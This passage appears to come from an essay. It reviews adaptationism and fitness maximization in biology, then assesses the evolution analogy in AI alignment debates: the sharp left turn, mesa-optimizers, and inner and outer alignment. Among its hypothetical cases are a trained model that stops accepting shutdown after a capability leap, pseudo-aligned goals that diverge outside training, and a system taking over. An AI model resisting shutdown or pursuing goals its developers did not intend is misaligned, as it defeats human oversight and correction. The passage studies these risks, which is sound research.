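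The researcher has added a trade-off to rescue the idea that the bird is optimal, which is exactly what Gould and Lewontin complained about. But researchers can test the trade-off by adding eggs to some nests and seeing whether those mothers raise fewer chicks the following year. If they don't, the explanation fails. The reply therefore works for researchers who carry out this second test, and much less well for those who stop once the model fits.

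Dennett responded more combatively in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that a dome can rest on other kinds of support, so the builders of St Mark's may have chosen the curved triangles partly because they suited mosaics. He also thought that biologists had repeatedly mistaken good design in nature for bad. The architectural point is a good reminder that a feature that is unavoidable under one plan can be optional under another. But a record of biologists finding purposes after long searches is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who keep searching for a purpose rarely report that there isn't one.

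### Three kinds of adaptationism

People in this debate often defend different claims. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, gives each claim a name:

| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Empirical adaptationism | Selection is so powerful and faces so few constraints that we can largely predict evolution from selection alone. |
| Explanatory adaptationism | The apparent design of organisms is the central question of biology, and selection is the answer. |
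| Methodological adaptationism | Looking for good design is the best way to study organisms. |

None of these implies either of the others. Parker and Maynard Smith's reply supports methodological adaptationism, which could be good advice even if selection were weak. If constraints are hard to observe directly, the gap between a real organism and the predicted optimum may be the best evidence of them. Conversely, a researcher could think selection is very powerful and still insist on ruling out other explanations first.

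Explanatory adaptationism can be true even if selection is rare. According to the neutral theory of molecular evolution, most genetic variation at the molecular level results from mutation and drift. Godfrey-Smith observes that this poses little problem for the biologist Richard Dawkins, who can reply that selection explains the small part that matters, such as eyes and wings. Godfrey-Smith thinks Dawkins and Dennett mostly hold this view but sometimes slip into claiming that selection has shaped nearly everything. They then need to answer the evidence about drift and constraints.

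Empirical adaptationism is the easiest of the three to test, at least in principle. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed comparing models that include only selection with models that also include other factors. If the selection-only models predict almost as well for the great majority of traits, the result supports empirical adaptationism. Godfrey-Smith would also compare models of equal complexity, since a researcher limited to ten parameters has to decide whether to use them all for selection.

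Evidence about how traits evolved cannot establish that apparent design is the central question of biology. Another biologist might care more about why there are so many species, or about reconstructing the tree of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of adaptationism as commitments about the state of nature, how to do science and what is important to study. The last is a normative commitment, and it is easy to miss in a sentence like "selection is the most important force in evolution".

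### Two populations that reach different kinds of maximum

Even if selection alone drove evolution, we would still have to ask what it maximizes. In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement across a landscape. In the version now common in textbooks, each location is a possible mix of genes in a population, and its height is the population's average fitness. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak, which may not be the highest.

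This picture works quite well for the gene variant that causes sickle-cell anaemia. People with two copies of the variant have the disease, while people with one copy are resistant to malaria. Suppose that, where malaria is common, people with no copies have a fitness of 0.9, those with one have a fitness of 1, and those with two have a fitness of 0.2. Let $q$ be the variant's share of all copies of the gene. If people mate at random, a copy of the variant is paired with an ordinary copy with probability $1 - q$ and with another copy of the variant with probability $q$. The two versions of the gene then have average fitnesses of

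$$\text{variant: } (1-q) + 0.2q = 1 - 0.8q \qquad \text{ordinary: } 0.9(1-q) + q = 0.9 + 0.1q$$

They are equal when $q = 1/9$, or about 0.11. The variant spreads below that frequency and declines above it. At this balance, average fitness is about 0.91, the highest that random mating allows, yet only about 20 percent of people have the fittest combination, which is one copy. That combination can't spread to everyone, because when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children have none and a quarter have two. If everyone had one copy, average fitness would drop from 1 to 0.775 in the next generation.

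Now suppose that organisms meet in random pairs, and each inherits a tendency to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get a fitness of 3 each, and two defectors get 1 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5. These are the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. If a share $x$ of the population cooperates, cooperators average $3x$ and defectors average $1 + 4x$, so defectors always do better. The population's average fitness is

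$$x \cdot 3x + (1-x)(1+4x) = 1 + 3x - x^2$$

When nearly everyone cooperates, average fitness is close to 3. As defectors spread, it falls steadily to 1. Selection, the only force in this model, drives average fitness to its minimum.

The final population is still optimal in one sense. A lone cooperator among defectors would get 0, so each defector is doing the best it can, given how the others behave. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. In the sickle-cell population, by contrast, average fitness is at its maximum, but most individuals are less fit than the best type. Anyone who says selection maximizes fitness therefore has to say whose fitness they mean. Birch adds that they should also say whether they are describing where evolution stops or its direction.

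Wright's picture can fail even when no organism's fitness depends on the others. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran constructed a model with two genes in which average fitness falls over time and the population settles far from any peak. This happens partly because selection depends on how well a gene's current carriers do, but sex then shuffles the genes into new combinations. For example, suppose each organism has one copy of each gene, and gene A works well only with B, and a only with b. The matched pairings have a fitness of 1 and the mixed pairings 0.5. A population that is half AB and half ab has an average fitness of 1. If organisms mate at random and the genes shuffle freely, a quarter of the offspring get a mixed pairing, and average fitness drops to 0.875.

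*Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a book chapter by the philosopher Samir Okasha, adds that even when populations do climb, they don't usually take the steepest route. Okasha therefore thinks it is misleading to compare the process of selection to someone choosing the best way to a goal.

### Fisher's theorem

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher seemed to have proved in 1930 that selection always increases average fitness, but he later gave an example in which average fitness fell. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" states that the rate of increase in fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variation that comes from adding up the average effects of individual genes. The theorem seems to rule out a fall in fitness because variance can't be negative.

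In 1972 George Price proposed a reading that removed the contradiction. On this reading, the theorem describes only part of the change in average fitness, the part that would occur if each gene kept its current average effect while its frequency changed. For separate generations, Birch writes it as

$$\Delta_F \bar{W} = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar{W}}$$

where $\bar{W}$ is average fitness and $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive genetic variance.

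The prisoner's dilemma shows how little this guarantees. When half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3, so average fitness is 2.25 and the variance is 0.5625. The formula gives an increase of 0.25. In the next generation, the cooperators' share falls to a third. If cooperators and defectors still averaged 1.5 and 3, average fitness would rise to 2.5. But both types now meet fewer cooperators, so cooperators average only 1 and defectors 2.33, and the population's average falls to 1.89.

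Fisher regarded changes like this as a deterioration of the environment. Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes what selection does in a constant environment, as long as the environment includes the other genes in the population. Birch replies that in cases like this one, selection changes the mix of genes whenever it acts, so that environment can't stay constant. That seems right, since the fall from 2.5 to 1.89 happened only because selection had removed cooperators. It would be odd to credit selection with the gain and blame the loss on something else. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that selection reliably raises average fitness.

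### Grafen's links

The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify a claim about individuals instead. *Should we ask for more than consistency of Darwinism with Mendelism?* (2019) says this "formal darwinism project" is meant to provide a foundation for thinking about design and adaptation at the level of the organism. The project doesn't rely on a landscape. *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014) stresses that fitness maximization, as biologists understand it, isn't the same as a system moving up a gradient.

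On one side, Grafen puts an optimization problem much like the bakery's. There is a set $X$ of possible traits or behaviours, and a solution is a member of $X$ that gives an organism the highest expected fitness relative to the population's average. On the other side is an equation due to Price, which in a simplified form reads

$$\Delta \bar{p} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, p)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $w$ is an organism's fitness and $p$ is a number it inherits, such as how many copies of a gene it has. If organisms with more copies tend to have more offspring, the gene becomes more common.

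Grafen proved several links between the two sides. If every organism has an optimal trait, no inherited difference is correlated with fitness, and nothing else in $X$ would be favoured if it appeared. The converse also holds. If all organisms are equally far from optimal, nothing changes for now, but a better trait would be favoured. If they differ in fitness, each gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with fitness.

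The first version of these proofs assumed that organisms don't affect each other's fitness, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma. Grafen later extended them to social behaviour by replacing fitness with inclusive fitness, which also counts an organism's effects on the reproduction of its relatives. For example, a bird might raise one fewer chick of its own to help its sister raise three more. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so the three extra chicks count as 1.5, and the bird's inclusive fitness rises by 0.5.

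The sickle-cell case is a problem here too. If everyone had exactly one copy of the variant, everyone would be optimal and, by Grafen's criteria, there would be nothing for selection to act on. But some people in the next generation would have no copies or two, and gene frequencies would start to change. The real balance at 0.11 is stable, yet it doesn't meet Grafen's criteria because people still differ in fitness. Birch concludes that the links don't connect optimal organisms with the points where evolution stops. Grafen has admitted that the links' treatment of such cases seems to contain "an element of evasion".

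Birch is more sympathetic in *Fitness maximization*, a shorter companion article. It suggests that Grafen has defined an unusual kind of equilibrium, at which all organisms are optimal. That still leaves open whether evolution tends to reach that equilibrium.

Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" describes one way natural selection might optimize organisms. Genetic details may temporarily stop an evolving population, as in the sickle-cell case, but a new mutation can start it moving again. For instance, a variant that gave malaria resistance without causing anaemia would spread. The final stop is a Nash equilibrium. Reaching it depends on suitable mutations arising before the environment changes, which no theorem can guarantee.

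Birch therefore doubts that a universal principle of fitness maximization exists. Researchers who study behaviour usually know little about the genes behind it, so they bet that the genetic details won't matter much. Birch thinks the bet is reasonable if they use optimality models to generate hypotheses, but not if they treat a model's success as knowledge of how a trait evolved. Many ecologists would probably like to claim more than a hypothesis, but they would first need to show that the genetics of the particular trait allowed it to reach the optimum.

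### When an organism can have a goal

Biologists often describe organisms as if they were agents, saying that swallows fly south because they want to escape the cold, or that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha asks when this is justified. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha holds that treating an evolved organism as an agent is often reasonable, but that treating natural selection itself as one tends to cause confusion. Okasha also finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, so the case for adaptationism has to rest on evidence about actual organisms.

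The main requirement is what Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own fitness. This requirement is not always met. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry genes on their X chromosome that destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer working sperm, but the genes spread because the surviving sperm carry them. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did served the ant's interests could not explain this behavior.

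Okasha thinks organisms usually have enough unity for us to talk about their goals, because they have evolved ways to suppress conflicts among their genes. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, even in people, so it can't determine exactly when we should stop talking about an organism's goals. In some flowering plants, for example, genes in the mitochondria stop the plant from producing pollen, which helps those genes spread. Okasha would attribute that goal to the genes and not to the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates what its genes are doing.

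Wilson is right that there is no sharp line, but appealing to tolerance makes the description too easy to defend. We could say that the ant tolerates the fluke, or that any organism tolerates whatever harms it. Okasha's requirement is more useful because an organism can fail it, and we can check by studying how its traits evolved.

An organism can pass without having anything like a goal in its head. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist might say that they want the queen's offspring to be raised instead. Okasha regards this as a metaphor for why the behaviour evolved, since a bee's nervous system is too simple for the literal version to be plausible. Experiments suggest that *Portia* spiders don't plan their routes to prey either, but choose their direction at each moment by a simple rule about whether they can see horizontal lines. They look like better candidates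 for having goals than bees do because they seem to study the route before they set out and take long detours, even losing sight of their prey on the way.

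## Evolution and humans as a model for AI training

Unlike honeybees, people have goals in the literal sense and can tell us what they are. Few would say that theirs is to spread their genes as widely as possible. Most couples who could raise a tenth child don't have one, and men don't bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Some AI researchers see this as a warning. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

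1. Evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans don't pursue inclusive fitness.
3. Training stands to an AI model as evolution stands to humans.
4. So a trained model may pursue something other than its training objective.

The word "may" matters a great deal here, because some writers have replaced it with something much stronger.

### From illustration to forecast

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer". It uses evolution and humans only to illustrate how one optimizer can produce another with a different objective. The reasons it gives for expecting this in AI are about machine learning.

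Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from the comparison in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for pessimism that Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He argues that training corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that works well in training and badly elsewhere. A hunter who is wrong about where deer drink goes hungry and learns better. If he also loves sweetness for its own sake, he does well as long as the only sweet foods are fruit and honey, so nothing corrects that taste before sweets become easy to get and it starts to harm him.

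Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts that the trouble will arrive suddenly, in a "sharp left turn". Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had no concept of fitness. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they didn't start eating to increase it, and they invented condoms. Soares similarly expects some AI system's abilities to leap far beyond its training. He argues that many kinds of training lead towards accurate thinking, because it helps with almost any task, but nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers wanted. A company might train a system to accept being shut down in hundreds of video games, see it comply every time, and find that it no longer complies after the leap.

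Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison central to their case against current training methods in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), by the blogger peralice, they write that most people don't care about genetic fitness "in the deep sense". They say people care about friendship, love and family, and maybe about passing on some of their traits.

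Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, criticized arguments that use evolution to predict how trained AI will behave. In the comments, Sotala distinguished two versions of these arguments and accepted only the weak one. The weak version holds that a goal that worked in training may produce different behaviour when circumstances change, though how different is unknown. The strong version holds that evolution gives us good reason to expect behaviour so far from the training objective that we would hardly recognize it.

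### Optimized for what?

The "for" in the first premise needs explaining, since selection has no goal and doesn't reliably maximize anything. Sotala thinks fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 36 pale, 48 medium and 16 dark ones, and lets all the pale moths breed, three quarters of the medium ones and half of the dark. The pale version of the colour gene rises from 60 to 67.5 percent of all copies. The pale version was fitter, but the breeder was selecting for paleness. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have been fitter.

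According to Sotala, the same goes for nature. Dark moths became common when factory soot blackened English cities and made them harder for birds to see, and the pale ones returned when the air got cleaner. In humans, evolution selected for wanting sex and caring about children, among many other things, and most people still do both.

A commenter replied that the breeder picks a colour and then decides which moths reproduce, while in the wild, the moths' success at surviving and reproducing determines which colour spreads. That seems right. Someone could have predicted the return of the pale moths from knowing that selection favoured whatever reproduced best in its surroundings, but not from knowing only that it had favoured dark ones. So "for fitness" does mean something, because fitness is the criterion that stayed the same while the favoured traits changed.

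Both descriptions are accurate, but one makes humans look much more wayward than the other. *The Standard Analogy*, by Zack Davis, illustrates this with an imaginary debate between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. We say that farmers breed cows for milk, although one could insist that they breed them for fitness. If we talked about nature the same way, Simplicia says, we would say that evolution optimized humans to mate, hunt, find allies and avoid disease, most of which humans do want to do.

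In AI training, the closest thing to fitness is the loss or the reward. As peralice points out, the argument then implies that AI systems won't want to minimize their loss. That alone is no cause for alarm, since a developer who trains a translation program wants good translations and doesn't need the program to care about its loss.

### Are eight billion people a failure?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, finds the same history encouraging. If success means having many copies of one's genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually caused species to fail by this measure, we might find ruins left by extinct, intelligent dinosaurs, and we don't. The absence of such ruins is weak evidence, because as far as anyone knows, only humans have ever been capable of leaving any.

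However, selection doesn't favour large populations as such. Readers of Cannell's essay pointed out that a gene can spread while shrinking the population, much as defection spread in the prisoner's dilemma, and that a gene that would enlarge the population disappears if its carriers have fewer offspring than their neighbours. Cannell answered that groups and species also compete, and that this competition limits the harmful genes.

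In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), Cannell continued the argument with TekhneMakre, another member of the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place. TekhneMakre cited people who could raise children but avoid pregnancy when they have sex. Cannell replied that in many species most individuals never reproduce, so individual failures are normal. But a couple who decide they would rather travel could have had children if they had wanted to, unlike a salmon that a bear catches before it can spawn. This difference matters because the second premise is about what people want.

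TekhneMakre also doubts that population is evidence of anyone's goals, because people develop technology for many reasons and, for the time being, more technology has meant more people. Cannell objected that calling the growth temporary assumes the pessimists' conclusion.

They are partly answering different questions. A species has no goals to compare with the selection criterion, so to test the second premise we have to look at individuals, most of whom clearly don't pursue fitness. Cannell is right, though, that this gap has not so far led to disaster as measured by that criterion. How much that can reassure AI developers depends on whether there will be many AI systems whose errors offset each other. Cannell says that a single system taking over the world would be more like a medieval person doing so by magic, and puts the chance of a reasonably good outcome for human fitness in that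 case at between 50 and 90 percent.

Others have changed what counts as success. Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, suggests that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas and rocks, and that humans may do very well at existing if they reach other galaxies. Commenters objected that selection can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction.

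peralice asks instead what a gene is. An organism could cheaply make extra copies of its DNA in every cell, but this wouldn't make it fitter, because fitness depends on spreading inherited traits and not on the number of molecules. People who want to pass on some of their traits, as the 2025 book allows, therefore already want something close to genetic success. This is a fair criticism of the book's wording, but wanting a child who takes after you is a long way from wanting as many as possible. As one commenter observed, people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could.

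Contraception may also be a worse example than it looks. Sotala notes that foragers limited their family size long before modern methods existed, and cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Some of these practices may have increased fitness, since a mother who can carry only one child between camps might raise more survivors if she has fewer births, just as a bird that lays four eggs can raise more young than one that lays five. This reasoning is harder to apply to a rich couple with one child.

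Some of the disagreement is about what the words mean. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares means only that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. A rebuttal, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, counted even a mediocre attempt that relies on proxies as optimizing. Its author later withdrew it because they were unsure what an optimizer was.

Soares treats it as a separate and more controversial claim that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system valued goodness the way people value fitness. A reader can accept the argument about condoms and still doubt this claim.

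### Evolution produced a learner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the third premise. A genome specifies a brain that learns, not an adult's mind. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in the 20 years evolution takes to make one. In most animals, what an individual learns is lost when it dies, but human culture passes some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, human abilities took off because culture removed the bottleneck on passing learning between generations.

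AI training has no such bottleneck. Evolution set only the brain's starting point and its rules for learning, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour. Pope says that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the system, give it an objective that doesn't mention human values, let it do billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and never intervene.

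Pope also argues that modern people's tastes formed in modern surroundings. In AI terms, someone who grew up near a supermarket is a new training run on different data, rather than an ancient forager whose behaviour changed on being moved there. Modern people therefore tell us little about what a finished model will do when it meets unfamiliar inputs.

Critics have questioned Pope's account of history. Long before humans existed, animals could pass on some of what they learned, as young monkeys do when they copy their parents. If a huge advantage was available to any species that could do this, it is odd that only humans gained it. Perhaps culture was a second evolutionary process, in which ideas like how to make fire spread and improved across many brains at once. Nobody knows exactly what started that process, so it is hard to rule out something similar among AI systems. A defender of Pope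 could answer that copying shows only what to do, while speech can also explain why it works.

Byrnes thinks Pope's story also leaves out people's ability to judge which ideas make sense and keep building on those, without which passing ideas on would not help. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them new data.

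Pope goes too far in concluding that we should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI. If human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years and people consciously devoted their lives to reproductive fitness, optimists would surely have cited that as reassuring, so the opposite finding has to count for something, even if not for much. The point about fresh training runs isn't entirely comforting, because developers also keep training new models on new data. If what a mind ends up wanting depends on the details of its training, developers have to get those details right every time.

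Pope's objection weakens Soares's version the most. If human abilities leapt because culture opened a channel between generations, the leap gives little reason to expect another where such a channel already exists. The objection weakens the modest claim about goals less, because that claim doesn't depend on the training being sudden or having two levels.

### Children, dogs and hens

Pope thinks a person's learning over a lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. Byrnes agrees, and compares the genome to the code that sets up a training run, lifetime learning to the training itself, and an adult to the trained model. On this view, evolution corresponds at most to the researchers' search for good settings.

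This comparison has its own warnings. Byrnes imagines Ev, a demigod who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She gave them a brain that learns and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tested them in Africa, where they did well, and then left them alone until 2025. When she returns, she finds people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. This surprises her, even though she chose every drive herself. AI developers have an advantage over her because they can watch their systems much more closely.

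Selective breeding is another possible model for AI training, because a breeder, like a developer, chooses what to reward. Davis's Simplicia expects that if people bred dogs for intelligence as well as friendliness, the dogs would stay roughly friendly even once they were smarter than us. Doomimir replies with two cases in which selection went wrong. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

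Each comparison shares something different with AI training:

| Process | What it changes | Who chooses what succeeds | When feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Nobody | Over generations |
| Selective breeding | Genes | The breeder | When the breeder picks parents |
| Learning in a lifetime | The brain | Innate drives, and partly other people | Throughout life |
| AI training | The network's parameters | The developer | At each update |

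Simplicia mainly emphasizes the amount of feedback. Natural selection depends only on which genes spread, so any drives that helped them spread were good enough. Developers can train a model on billions of examples of what it should output, which leaves much less room for strange solutions.

More feedback helps only if it measures the right thing. Suppose a hen lays one extra egg a week by bullying her neighbours, who together lay three fewer. A breeder who counted each hen's eggs every hour would still choose the bully, because the bully's score leaves out her neighbours' losses. Feedback on familiar cases may also fit several goals that lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

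Simplicia and Doomimir disagree about how precisely an AI system's goals must be specified. Doomimir suggests that our survival might require specifying 100 bits of those goals. In that case, a random choice would succeed about once in $10^{30}$ tries, and training that makes behaviour more humanlike might supply only a few of the bits. Simplicia suspects that an approximation would keep much of the value. The examples of evolution and dog breeding can't settle this disagreement, because it depends on which futures are good enough.

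A language model can explain inclusive fitness and give a fair account of what its developers want, and none of the biological cases has an equivalent. Our ancestors could not have wanted inclusive fitness as such, because nobody had thought of it, and peralice doubts that genes could reliably specify an adult who wants anything so abstract. Training a language model can build on a concept the model already has, although a model can understand what its developers want without wanting it too.

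### A standard that nobody set

Soares calls the human case a failure of alignment and Cannell calls it a success. Both treat a selection criterion as a standard that organisms can meet or fail, which is a value judgement that doesn't come from biology. Selection describes which genes became more common. It doesn't imply that anyone had a duty to reproduce, or that a woman with twelve children has done better than a woman with none.

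During the debate with Cannell, TekhneMakre came to agree that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, and proposed two terms. An agent is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected it by one criterion and it pursues something else. It is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it acts against that agent's goals. Humans can be selection-misaligned with evolution but not values-misaligned with it, because evolution isn't an agent.

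Because evolution is not an agent, some questions about what it wants have no answer. Byrnes asks how Ev, a personified evolution, would feel if people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule. She might be delighted or appalled, depending on what we decide she wanted, and she would have designed the same humans either way. The choice of humans as the test case is also ours. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024) points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life. People who worry about AI pick humans because they are interested in intelligence, which is a sensible reason but leaves them with a single example.

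Unlike evolution, AI developers and the people a system affects have wishes that the system can frustrate. But those wishes aren't the training objective. If a reward model favours long answers, a chatbot that values length for its own sake is aligned with its selection criterion but isn't what anyone wanted. Conversely, most people are glad that humans don't live to maximize their reproductive fitness. TekhneMakre, for example, feels revulsion at the thought of a world populated only by copies of TekhneMakre.

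Human evolution is still an existence proof that a process that selects strongly by one criterion can produce a capable planner that pursues something else. Sotala, Byrnes and peralice all accept roughly this much. One case is enough to refute the claim that a system trained on an objective must adopt it. But we can't infer from one case how often trained models will end up with other goals, how different those goals will be, or whether the difference will appear suddenly.

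Peralice argues that the comparison is out of date for such questions. Knowing that most wars kill fewer than a million people might help us forecast the next war, but once a war is under way, we should estimate its casualties from reports instead. Similarly, researchers can now study how trained models behave on unfamiliar inputs. One commenter on the essay added that the worry doesn't depend on evolution. We can't tell from a low loss how a network achieves it, so we can't infer from the loss alone what the network will do outside its training.

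## Mesa-optimizers: trained models that are themselves optimizers

A network with a low loss may have learned a large collection of heuristics, or it may have learned to search for good answers itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a network that searches a mesa-optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A car's route planner is an optimizer because its code compares routes by their travel times. A bottle cap isn't one, however well it works, because it doesn't search. A trained network would qualify if gradient descent had produced a similar search in its parameters, whether or not anyone intended it.

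Mesa-optimizers were earlier called "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace that term, partly because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and had "anthropomorphic connotations". They stress that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and not a small agent inside it. But their paper still uses some anthropomorphic language. It describes the training process as "incentivized to look for a highly compressed policy", although gradient descent only adjusts parameters along a gradient and has nothing to gain.

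### Two optimizers and three objectives

The training process is the base optimizer, and its base objective is the loss or reward by which it selects parameters. The mesa-objective is whatever the trained model uses to compare options in its own search. If the model searches perfectly, the two are related like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, E[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\, E[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

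Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for its policy, the rule by which it acts. Training scores the policy without measuring $O_{\text{mesa}}$ directly. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and training rewards light. A model that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will behave identically and so get the same reward.

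The difference can matter after training. In another of the paper's examples, a model learns to find the door in training mazes where every door happens to be red. It then enters a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors. Hubinger and colleagues call the model robustly aligned if it goes to the door, and only pseudo-aligned if it goes to the red objects.

A system's behavioral objective is the one an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a brick has one, since we can define an objective that awards a point for behaving exactly as the brick does. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective to be more informative, because the model selects its actions by their scores.

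They use these terms to divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the programmers' intended goal and the base objective. Inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. If the programmers wanted the model to find doors and rewarded it for doing so, its preference for red objects is a failure of inner alignment only.

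The researcher Alex Turner rejects this way of dividing the work, in which developers write a loss function that captures what we want and then get a model to care only about that function. According to CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), Turner thinks every step of the plan contains an unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. For example, if developers could teach a model honesty with a crude reward, a gap between the two objectives would be welcome.

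### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues thought that mesa-optimizers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. One reason to expect them is that search copes well with variety. In the paper's toy model, an environment contains $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimization power. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a search procedure that contributes $x$ bits whenever the model runs, and spreads the rest evenly over ready-made responses. Each situation then receives

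$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x)$ is $x^2$. With 10 situations, the best value of $x$ is 5, so training should use 25 bits on search. With 60 situations, the best value is 30, so training should use 900 bits.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that no response works in two situations. If "slow down when you can't see" helps in half of them, training only has to learn it once, and ready-made responses do much better than the formula implies. The model also assumes that training finds the best division of effort, but gradient descent moves by small improvements, and half a search procedure may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues raise this last problem themselves, and say that the toy model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

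Their other main reason is that search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. Suppose the route through a maze has 10,000 forks, and the model must go left or right at each one. Storing the route takes about 10,000 bits, while a program that explores any maze and backs out of dead ends might take 2,000. If training favours short descriptions, it could produce the maze-solving program even though it used only one maze.

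Ivan Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. A short program can be extremely slow. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order, which for 20 items takes about 2.4 quintillion shuffles on average. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a computation of fixed size. Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. To look three moves ahead in chess, with 30 legal moves each time, it would have to evaluate 27,000 positions with only about 185,000 operations for each. It might play better if it used all 5 billion operations to evaluate the current position well.

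Evolution did favour short descriptions, because it had to fit the instructions for a brain into DNA. Vendrov and the 2019 paper both say that gradient descent has no such bottleneck, since it sets each parameter directly. Vendrov still expects search in places with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. The fixed budget also limits a model less when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, because each word gives it another pass through the network. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that the ability to save and reuse intermediate results would make mesa-optimization more likely.

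Part of the dispute is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses it to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best. John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, points out that people rarely plan that way. Someone who needs groceries finds a free hour and then picks a shop near wherever they will be, without listing whole plans. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any procedure that takes in a goal from a wide range and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a procedure can call itself to solve parts of a problem. For example, it might plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by first finding a route to Sacramento. Wentworth thinks this reuse makes the procedure compact enough for training to favour.

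Vendrov replies that Wentworth's definition covers methods that compute an answer directly, without comparing candidates. *Searching for Search* goes further, saying that "we don't even know what 'search' is". Search in Wentworth's broad sense seems more likely to emerge than search in Vendrov's narrow sense. But finding it in a network would tell us less, because a procedure that accepts many goals need not have one of its own.

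Some later writers have dropped this caution. *Institutional AI* (2026) presents much the same reasons as "three converging pressures" that make mesa-optimization "likely in capable systems". *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which teaches the term to students, claims only that searching can be advantageous, but it compares searching only with memorizing a good output for every situation. It leaves out rules of thumb that work in many situations, which Hubinger and colleagues thought most models of their time had learned.

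### What the term assumes

To call a model a mesa-optimizer is to assume at least four things about it:

1. It contains an objective that we could, in principle, separate from the rest of what it has learned.
2. It contains a search procedure that we could separate from its knowledge and habits.
3. It uses the same objective from one situation to the next.
4. Its search makes its behaviour coherent, so that it pushes the world in a consistent direction.

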